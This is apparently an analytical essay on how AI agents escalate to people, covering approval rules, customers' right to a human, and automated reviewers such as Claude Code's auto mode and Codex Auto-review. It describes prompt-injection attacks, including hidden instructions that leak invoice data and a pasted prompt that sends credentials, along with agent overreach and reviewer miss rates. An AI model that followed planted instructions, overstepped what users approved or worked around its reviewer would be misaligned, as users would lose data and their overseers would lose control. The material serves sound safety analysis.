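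But the function acts on labels from an earlier step that reads the ticket. If that step misses the stolen card, the function gets no warning. Rules about actions are less prone to this failure than rules about topics. Code can read the amount in a payment request directly, but someone or something has to interpret a customer's message before code can identify it as a fraud case.

Rules can also be too blunt. One agent sent a whole ticket to a person if any request in it was risky, even if the other four out of five were routine questions. Its developer had set all the rules and thresholds using ten labelled examples, and later recommended using 30 to 50. Writing the rules in code made the agent's decisions predictable but couldn't make up for the lack of data.

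### How many requests a rule produces

The main practical argument for targeted rules is that few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimates the share at 0.8%. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would request approval 8 times under a rule that covers only irreversible actions, and 1,000 times under a blanket rule. If each request takes half a minute, the targeted rule would take four minutes of someone's time and the blanket rule more than eight hours. The blanket rule may well be less safe too, if it leads to what AWS calls "rubber-stamp approvals".

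Approval requests become much more frequent in work that consists largely of changing records and sending messages. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, doing customer service and office tasks, and counted how often different rules would have required approval. Their own rule, which requires approval for any action that is compensable or worse, would have produced 1,904 requests over 8,761 actions in ordinary tasks, or 217 per 1,000. Of the 770 tasks the agent completed successfully, only 119 would have run without a request.

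A narrower rule covering only high-severity actions would have required approval 124 times per 1,000. But the recordings also included attacks, in which text planted in the agent's materials steered it towards something harmful. In the 29 successful attacks where Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action, the narrower rule would have required approval in 9, and their own rule in all 29. So a firm can't assume that a short list of obviously dangerous actions will cover most of the danger.

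An agent that refuses risky actions outright doesn't need to ask for approval, but it often can't do its job. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that blocks any change it can't find a good enough way to reverse, using six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from a successor to τ-bench. The filter raised the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, the stronger models' scores dropped sharply, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. This may be because retail customers often want changes that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling an order. The scores measure only task completion, so they would miss any harmful mistakes the filter prevented. Still, the results favour asking for approval over blocking an action when a customer might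 legitimately want it.

### When reversibility depends on the circumstances

The reversibility of an action often varies with the circumstances, but the tiers treat it as fixed. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting. Closing a tab could therefore belong in different tiers depending on the browser and the page.

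Undoing an action can also do damage. In another test, an agent edited a file, someone else added a paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed both the agent's edit and the other person's paragraph. A more careful method, which compared the versions, kept the new paragraph when the two edits were in different places. When they overlapped, it left the file alone, and a person would have to sort out the edits.

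People also disagree about where actions belong. Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 of the tools, and his ratings matched his and Waghmare's draft list on only 75, mostly because he placed tools in stricter classes. They also compared the list with the labels that tools carry under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Of 481 tools, 61 would need approval under one system but not the other. Two firms that both require approval for "irreversible actions" could therefore have quite different rules.

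A firm can judge each action together with its circumstances and choose the stricter class when in doubt, which is safer but produces more requests. It can also make actions more reversible by saving the earlier state first, so that the agent no longer needs permission. In the replay, this removed only one of the 1,904 requests in ordinary tasks, because it works only for changes that stay private, and hardly any requests involved such changes. Backups are still worth having, as long as the agent can't delete them.

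### When harmless steps add up

A rule that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a rule that checks only those things would allow it, and a person who sees only the request would probably approve it too.

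One remedy is to write rules about sequences of actions. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, once an agent has read any data, an action that could send data out counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. A simpler rule that requires approval for every change would have triggered a request in 18 of the 29 attacks. Waghmare and Sufi's rule would have covered the other 11 too, with only nine more requests in ordinary tasks. However, it would have caught those 11 only because it treats visits to web pages as possible leaks, and an approved list wouldn't help in the invoice case, because the auditor would be on it.

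Another remedy is to show the approver the combined effect of the agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that shows this effect alongside the user's original restriction, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 33% for those who had a full log of the agent's steps and 24% for those who saw the combined effect. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Participants with the new prompt took about twice as long as those with the conventional one (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. A firm can accept these drawbacks when 8 in 1,000 actions need approval, but hardly when 217 do.

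### Too many rules, and approving a plan instead

Approval rules tend to accumulate because a firm has an obvious reason to add one after an accident, but nobody gets credit for removing one that has never caught anything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* points out that overly coarse tiers block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. Atlassian advises firms to remove any checkpoint where people approve without reading, and warns that the number of approvals doesn't show whether anyone caught a mistake. For less dangerous work, it suggests that people audit a sample of the agent's finished work. Sampling can't replace approval for irreversible actions, because the audit would come too late to prevent them.

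A firm can also ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. In the invoice case, the agent might propose to read the invoices, calculate the totals and email them to the auditor. The user approves all three steps at once and can see how they fit together, which helps as long as people are willing to reject a bad plan.

Approving the plan would not have protected the invoices by itself, because the plan was fine and the agent departed from it later. Software has to check each action against what the user approved, including where a file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this. When it was used to block actions, the share of runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43% to 5%.

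It is harder to decide how precise the plan should be. If it specifies every step, the agent will have to come back whenever it finds something unexpected, but if it says only "resolve the billing dispute", it authorises almost anything. Plans therefore suit routine tasks whose steps a firm can predict. When the details of a payment or deletion emerge only during the work, the firm still needs the agent to request separate approval just before acting, when the approver can see the exact amount or data.

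## Giving customers a person when they ask

The third view is that the customer should decide when a person gets involved, whereas weighing costs or writing approval rules leaves that decision to the firm. If a customer asks for a member of staff, the agent should transfer them, even if it has a good answer ready. Intercom's Fin already does this when the request is clear, but other firms make customers try everything the agent can offer first.

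### Why the firm's own threshold may be too low

The firm pays the wages of the staff who handle escalated work, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on the customer, so a firm that counts only its own costs will escalate too rarely. In the earlier example, a review cost $4 and the firm bore $10 of a $40 mistake, so it set its threshold at 0.60 instead of 0.90.

A legal claim can push some of the loss back onto the firm, but hardly anyone will bring one over a $40 credit. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, recalls that Air Canada had to repay a customer $880 after its chatbot made up a refund policy, although the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's actions.

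Customers also know things the agent doesn't. A $40 error may be a nuisance to one household and put another into overdraft, and the agent may not be able to tell which from the conversation. Asking for a person usually means waiting, so customers with little at stake have a reason not to ask. A request is therefore evidence about the stakes, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

A right to ask for a person is worth little without a reasonable limit on the wait. The firm decides how many staff to employ, so it can offer everyone a person and still make the queue so long that people with serious problems give up.

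### What customers tell surveys

The research firm Gartner surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026, and 87% said it was essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer a way to reach a person (Gartner, 2026). Half said the technology makes dealing with companies easier. Someone can like getting a quick answer and still want to reach a person when it's wrong. People unwilling to use AI for service most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. A firm that hides this option to keep its containment rate up may be discouraging people from using the agent at all.

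A bad experience can also cost the firm later savings. A second release on the survey from Gartner (2026) reports that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Suppose a customer will contact the firm five more times, and each contact the agent handles saves $4. If one mistake makes that customer insist on staff every time, the firm loses another $20. Adding this to the $10 it already bears would raise its own threshold from 0.60 to about 0.87. A firm that counts later savings therefore has some reason to hand over more cases even without a law.

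These are stated preferences, which the same survey suggests can differ widely from behaviour. In it, 49% were open to using a company's chatbot had one been on offer, but only 7% used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service contact. Part of that gap must come from companies that didn't offer one. Still, people can easily call access to a person essential when the question doesn't involve a queue or a higher price. The 87% figure doesn't measure how often they would use the option or how long they would wait.

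In that contact, customers were also about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as to have used the company's chatbot. Many evidently don't mind asking an AI system for help. Their reluctance seems to have more to do with the company's chatbot and what happens when it fails.

The consultancy Bain argues in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) that when a member of staff refuses to reverse a fee, the customer will get angry, perhaps ask for a supervisor, and eventually move on. When a bot refuses, Bain says, most people won't accept the decision and will insist on a person, "if only to have someone to argue with". This is Bain's judgment, and it reports no test of it. It fits the refund dispute over the outage, where the third view entitles the customer to a manager even though the agent was right about the contract. A manager with some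 discretion might offer a smaller credit that the agent had no authority to give.

### Why people avoid a chatbot that may only delay them

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people's choices had consequences for them. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) began with a survey of 400 people, in two waves, about a recent contact with a chatbot or with staff. The ranges below cover both waves.

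| | Chatbot | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Problem solved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Chatbots answered quickly but usually failed. Newer agents may well do better than the ones these people remembered, but past failures still influence what customers expect.

Kagan and colleagues then tested this trade-off in a series of paid experiments. Each participant chose 33 times between waiting in line for a member of staff, who always solved the problem, and going straight to a chatbot with a known chance of failing. If the chatbot failed, they had to wait in line for staff. Participants then sat through three of their choices in real time before they could collect their pay, so a slow choice could keep them waiting longer.

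Write b for the time the chatbot takes, p for its chance of solving the problem, and t for the time it takes to wait for staff and be served. Going to staff takes t. Trying the chatbot first takes b + (1 − p)t on average, so it is faster when

b < pt

In the version with short waits, each stage typically lasted 20 seconds, so t was 40 seconds. With a chatbot that succeeds half the time, customers spend an average of 40 seconds, the same as going straight to staff. With one that succeeds 75% of the time, the average falls to 30 seconds, but customers still spend 60 seconds whenever the chatbot fails.

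Participants picked the chatbot route less often than someone who cared only about average time, who would have picked it in about half of the choices. Even when it was faster on average, the share who picked it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than time savings alone would predict.

Dislike of machines explains little of this. In a preliminary test, the two routes took the same time and differed only in whether a chatbot or a person appeared to provide the service, and 56 of 113 people chose the person. In the main experiment, some participants saw two unnamed routes with no mention of chatbots, and they still avoided the one with a possible second stage. Others were offered a two-stage route with no uncertainty, because everyone who took it went through both stages and knew how long each would last. They chose it only about 4.4 of 11 times, when choosing by average time would have given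 5.5.

Kagan and colleagues use the term "gatekeeper aversion" for people's dislike of both being passed from one stage to the next and not knowing whether it will happen. Calling the first stage a chatbot clearly reduced its use only when they doubled the waits. In a more realistic version, with research assistants playing the staff in a live chat, use of the chatbot fell by another 7 points.

These waits lasted seconds, and nobody had a real problem such as a stolen card or an unpaid bill. But the formula suggests that many real customers who skip the chatbot are making a sensible choice. Suppose reaching staff and getting help takes ten minutes, and the chatbot solves 38% of problems, the middle of the range in the survey. Trying the chatbot first saves time on average only if it takes less than 3.8 minutes, including any time it spends giving wrong answers before handing over.

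### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example of a firm that automated its support and then promised customers a person. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, resolving them in under two minutes on average. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 people. That December, the company said it had hired nobody for a year.

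In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He now thought it critical to tell customers that they could always speak to a person if they wanted to. Klarna began a pilot with freelance support staff who choose their own hours and can work from anywhere in Sweden.

The reversal was smaller than many headlines implied. The pilot had two people when Ivanova reported on it. A spokesperson told her that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, still wasn't replacing employees who left. One aim of the pilot was to replace thousands of outsourced workers, so part of the change was from one kind of human support to another. The trade publication CX Dive reported that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries.

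Customers could apparently already reach staff before the promise. Gergely Orosz, who writes about technology, tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it repeated the documentation and quickly passed him on to a person. Siemiatkowski's remarks were mostly about the quality of human support, which can be poor even when customers can ask for a person at any time.

Klarna also told CX Dive that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the assistant's launch, which is hard to reconcile with an admission of lower quality. Perhaps the assistant handled simple questions well while people with complicated ones got worse service than before, but Klarna's figures don't separate the two groups.

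Klarna has evidently kept automating while promising a person to anyone who asks. In November 2025, CXM (2025) reported Klarna's claim that the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million. Mukherjee (2026), in *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*, reports Siemiatkowski's statement that a growing share of Klarna's employees will support customers, but that share could rise simply because other jobs disappear. On 17 November 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users another AI assistant, which helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. Klarna's own announcements can't show how easily customers reach a person.

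### A legal right to a person

Klarna can withdraw its promise at any time, but Spain's Law 10/2025 makes a similar one compulsory (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The law covers firms of any size that provide certain basic services in Spain: water, gas and electricity, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers there, wherever they are based, if they or their corporate group had at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous year. Firms that outsource their customer support are still covered.

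In Spain, automated answering can't be the only form of customer service. A firm that uses a chatbot must let customers use its main menu to ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and that person must reply in real time. An airline there therefore couldn't rely on the rule in τ-bench's airline policy, which allows transfers only for requests the agent can't handle.

The law also requires firms to meet 95% of requests for a person, "on average", in under three minutes. This wording awkwardly combines a percentage with an average. If a firm may average over a whole year, it could meet the target and still leave people waiting on the day its systems fail, when they need staff most. Customers unhappy with the first person can ask for a supervisor, and a firm may not cut someone off because the wait is too long. On the phone, people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities go first.

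Firms must prove that they comply by measuring the quality of their service, normally every year, hiring an accredited auditor to check the measurements, and publishing the results. They also can't send a satisfaction survey until they have resolved the customer's problem.

Some customers have a weaker right to reach a person. Sector rules take precedence in telecoms and finance, and Spain's amended telecoms law lets operators use automated answering as long as they guarantee a person "in the last instance". A phone company may therefore be able to make customers go through a chatbot before they reach staff, which an electricity company can't do. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Legal bites on consumer protection in Spain (I)* (2026), also finds it striking that the state demands much less of its own public services than of businesses.

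The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives firms twelve months to adapt. The certification company Kiwa gives the deadline as 28 December 2026 in *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, while Clifford Chance gives it as 27 December. As of early December 2026, the deadline is about three weeks away, so there is no full year of results to show whether firms can meet the three-minute limit or what it costs them.

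In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. As introduced, the bill would make firms tell customers when they are dealing with AI and transfer them on request to a person in the country. It would also penalise companies that move call centres abroad. The location requirement has more to do with protecting jobs, since a customer with a billing problem may not care where the person who fixes it works.

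### Habit, queues and other people's time

Opponents can turn the argument about costs around. The firm ignores part of the customer's loss, but a customer who asks for a person ignores the firm's wages. Take the same $40 mistake, of which the firm bears $10 and the customer $30, and suppose that waiting for staff costs the customer the equivalent of $1. If staff always get the case right, the thresholds are:

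| Whose costs count | Cost of involving staff | Cost of a mistake | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | $4 | $10 | 0.60 |
| The customer's | $1 | $30 | 0.97 |
| Both | $5 | $40 | 0.88 |

When the agent is 92% likely to be right, a well-informed customer will still ask for a person, because the agent's mistakes would cost the customer $2.40 on average and waiting costs only $1. Counting everyone's costs, however, the handoff costs $5 and avoids an average loss of $3.20. Letting customers decide when to escalate replaces a confidence threshold that is too low with one that is somewhat too high. The second error is smaller in this example, but it grows as staff become more expensive or mistakes become less serious.

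Some customers ask for a person out of habit rather than calculation, even for a delivery date that the agent could give them in seconds. Experiments by Kagan and colleagues partly support this, since people often chose staff when the chatbot route was faster on average. But they did so mainly because they disliked transfers and uncertainty, which a firm can address. Participants who had used chatbots outside the experiment chose the chatbot more often, so some of the reluctance may fade. Bain thinks people could eventually accept a refusal from a bot if they learn that staff give the same answer, though it warns that this may take many years.

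Unnecessary requests for a person make other customers wait longer, and the delay grows quickly when staff are busy. If one member of staff can handle ten cases an hour, the textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and cases of varying length, gives an average wait of 24 minutes at eight requests an hour and 54 minutes at nine. Someone with a stolen card may be stuck behind people with questions the agent could have answered. A limit like Spain's forces the firm to hire more staff instead, and it may recover the cost through higher prices for everyone.

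A firm can shorten the queue for staff without taking away the customer's choice. Kagan and colleagues found that showing people the average total time for each route raised use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer. When waits were short, more people chose a chatbot that admitted when it couldn't help than one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. They also used the results to model a support centre where customers whom the chatbot fails wait 10% less for staff than those who went straight to the queue. At the level of congestion where it saved most, this shorter wait alone cut staffing costs by between 11.5% and 14.7%, depending on how capable the chatbot was. All three measures together saved up to 19.7%. These savings come from a simulation and shrink when the queue is very short or very long, but the idea is sensible because customers risk less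 by trying the chatbot if its failure doesn't send them to the back of the queue.

A harder problem is that customers ask for a person when they are dissatisfied, whether or not the agent is wrong. In the refund dispute, the customer asks for a manager although the agent is right. A customer who believes an agent's false promise of a refund has no reason to ask, so no button or time limit will help them. Gartner accordingly advises firms to keep a clear path to staff and to let the AI attempt a solution only when its confidence is high. The firm then still needs a confidence threshold, and the customer's request provides a second way to reach a person when that threshold is too low.

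## Letting software review actions while people step in

A coding agent that must ask before every command can interrupt its user dozens or even hundreds of times a day. On the fourth view, people should stop approving individual actions. Instead, software should check risky actions before they run, users should watch the work and interrupt if it goes wrong, and the agent should ask for their help only in exceptional cases.

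Part of the argument for software review is its lower cost. If a mistake costs $40 and the reviewer catches 83% of wrong actions, the earlier formula for approval requests gives a threshold of 0.88 when a person does the review for $4. When software does it for one cent, the threshold rises to 0.9997, so almost every action is worth checking. The formula leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake, which matter more as the number of checks grows.

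Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people push back when a question seems worth their time, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% isn't a count of dangers caught. Many users have stopped answering the small questions altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, and for those users the realistic alternative to review by software is no review.

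### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use tracked how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn here starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

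Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can notice trouble and intervene.

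The figures are only weak evidence for that reading. As the news site The Decoder noted, experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. While 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in roughly 3 turns out of 100. The study also compared experience separately with auto-approval per session and interruptions per turn, so it doesn't show that people were watching the sessions they had set to run freely.

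The agent's own questions matter at least as much. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It also stopped to offer a choice of approaches, gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). Asking more on harder tasks suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may still ask at the wrong moments or ask needlessly.

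The study also covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and the 0.8% estimate for irreversible actions comes from this data. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for the most complex, where an agent has more chances to go wrong. As possible explanations, Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

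All of this data comes from one company's customers, and Claude assigned the labels. When Anthropic checked some of them by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes reported a person where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit on the involvement visible in the data. Some customers may have staff who check the work later, which Anthropic could not see. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the shift towards auto-approval may be people changing a setting they had disliked from the start. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions has chosen to keep using the product, while people who had a bad experience may have left.

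The study contains little evidence about results. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is encouraging, but the models and the product improved over the same months, and a task can succeed and still have harmful side effects. Code is also unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it. Anthropic expects people to move more slowly from approving actions to watching them in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

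### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode puts the fourth view into practice by having an automated reviewer take over approvals from the user. Anthropic released it as a preview on 24 March 2026 and explains the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Suppose a user says "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a codebase. The agent finds old branches on the shared server and prepares a command to delete them. The command goes through these steps:

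1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. The agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review, because version control lets the user inspect and undo such edits. The user's own rules can allow or forbid other actions. Rules broad enough to permit almost any command stop applying in auto mode, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. The delete command fits no exemption, so it goes on to review.
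2. The reviewer makes a fast check. It answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it lets an action through, the action runs at once.
3. If the fast check flags the action, the same model looks again at the same material, this time reasoning step by step. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. Here the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and nobody can easily restore the shared ones, so the reviewer blocks the command.
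4. The agent gets a reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around it. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user what they meant.

The reviewer deliberately receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't get an action approved by asserting that it is safe, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. A separate filter screens what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text.

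Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer more or less information. When the reviewer also received the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The middle option Anthropic chose has a drawback too. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a little more information, including the project's standing instructions and, before commands that could discard work, whether any unsaved changes would be lost.

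After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. This escalation threshold is a number of blocks rather than a probability, and users can't change it, according to Anthropic's current documentation. When the agent runs as an unattended background job, it may have nobody to ask. Claude Code originally ended the job in that case. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

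Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. This is in tension with the February study, in which Anthropic called an agent's readiness to stop and ask an important safety property. Asking which branches the user meant could have kept the delete command from reaching the reviewer.

### What the first error rates can show

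Anthropic published three tests alongside the design in March 2026. The first measures how often the reviewer blocks safe actions, and the other two measure how often it allows dangerous ones.

| Actions tested | What counts as an error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Allowing it | 6.6% | 17% |
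| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Allowing it | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also dismisses some correct ones. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because users would go straight back to running without checks if the reviewer blocked one harmless action in twelve.

Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches, so that ten out of 10,000 are dangerous. At the combined rates, the reviewer would block about eight of those ten and miss about two, while also blocking 40 harmless actions. Five out of six blocks would be false alarms. That would be intolerable if each one interrupted a person, but here the agent usually just has to try again.

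The 17% figure deserves the most attention because it describes real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. It is also the least certain, since it is based on nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The test cases weren't a random sample either. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. The company also tuned the fast check on these same cases, which tends to make a system look better than it will on new ones. The test does show that misses are common enough to plan for. Anthropic says auto mode is clearly better than running without checks, but concedes that it is arguably worse than carefully reviewing each action.

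### From preview to default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users in July 2026. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default on 14 August, at first for new sessions on individual and small-team plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, including for customers who use the models through cloud providers such as Amazon, though organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again starting with individual and team plans. Within seven months, review by software had gone from an experiment to the default for most users.

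OpenAI released a comparable feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. It must request permission to act outside the sandbox, and with Auto-review a second agent answers the request. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

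The two companies made nearly opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer in Codex typically reads the agent's visible messages and the outputs of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up itself. This lets it check where a file name or a job number came from, but it is also more exposed to planted text and to the agent's own account of what it is doing.

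They also count refusals differently. Codex interrupts the turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's limit of 20 covers the whole session. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a harmless session would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions. A rolling count seems the better trigger for work that lasts all night, because it avoids penalising long tasks and responds faster to a sudden run of bad behaviour.

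In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. Anthropic's figure was 83%, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, so the figures can't be used to rank the two systems.

### Mistaking what the user agreed to

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. The agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, and the reviewer approved it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar once before. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

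An advantage of asking users is that they know what they meant, while a software reviewer has to infer it from a few lines of text. Even an inattentive user has information that a more capable model might never recover.

Anthropic's current documentation leaves less room for misunderstanding. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, and permission normally covers only one action. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks the time has come to push. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the restriction. Jason Lemkin's ban on changes to his database would have needed a fixed rule to avoid this risk.

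Sometimes a user really does consent to an action, but only because someone has tricked them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like a routine task, but one step was to send the employee's credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer checking for the user's permission would have found it, because the instruction came from the user.

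Anthropic later decided that user consent should not be enough to allow some actions. The reviewer should now never approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This amounts to a rule about kinds of action, as the second view recommends, but a model applies it instead of ordinary code.

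### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. If an agent and its reviewer learned from similar data, they may misjudge the same commands. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied a simple version, in which two models judge the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept can't exceed the error rate of the better model. It also can't fall below the product of their error rates unless the models tend to err on different cases.

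If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 4% of those claims. If they always err together, both will accept 20%, and the second model adds nothing. The paper measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in models' answers. At that level, both models in this example would accept 8%. The second would still catch most of what the first missed, but twice as many false claims would get past the pair as when errors are unrelated. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot.

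Supporters reply that an agent and its reviewer have slightly different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and so tends to treat a permission boundary as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer isn't trying to complete that task. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which keeps the reviewer from adopting the agent's reasoning. These measures address errors of motive and framing, but they do less about gaps in knowledge. If both models fail to predict that a harmless-looking command will wipe a shared disk, keeping their reasoning separate won't help.

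By default, Claude Code's reviewer is another Claude model, Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable, the reviewer can be the same model that is doing the work. A firm worried that the reviewer will make the same errors as the model it checks should at least avoid that arrangement for its riskiest tasks.

Trębacz and colleagues also don't present Auto-review as protection against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Such an agent could word its requests to look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. They say that catching it requires separate monitoring, including of the agent's reasoning.

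### Limiting what the agent can reach

The programmer and writer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep anyone safe, and thinks auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he objects to relying on a model's judgment at all. In a post on the new default, Willison (2026) worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. For instance, an outside software package could contain instructions to run a second package that steals data, presented as a routine part of testing. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

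Later that month Willison reported that an outside researcher had found an attack that got past auto mode. In another 2026 post, he describes one way to limit access, which is to keep the agent outside a sandbox and run its code inside. A mistake or planted instruction in that code can then damage only what the sandbox contains.

Anthropic largely agrees with the principle. It acknowledges that any defence based on probabilities will miss something, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach. Limiting access also means people have fewer requests to answer. An early sandbox for Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%, and in the Codex example 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI pairs Auto-review with network rules that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

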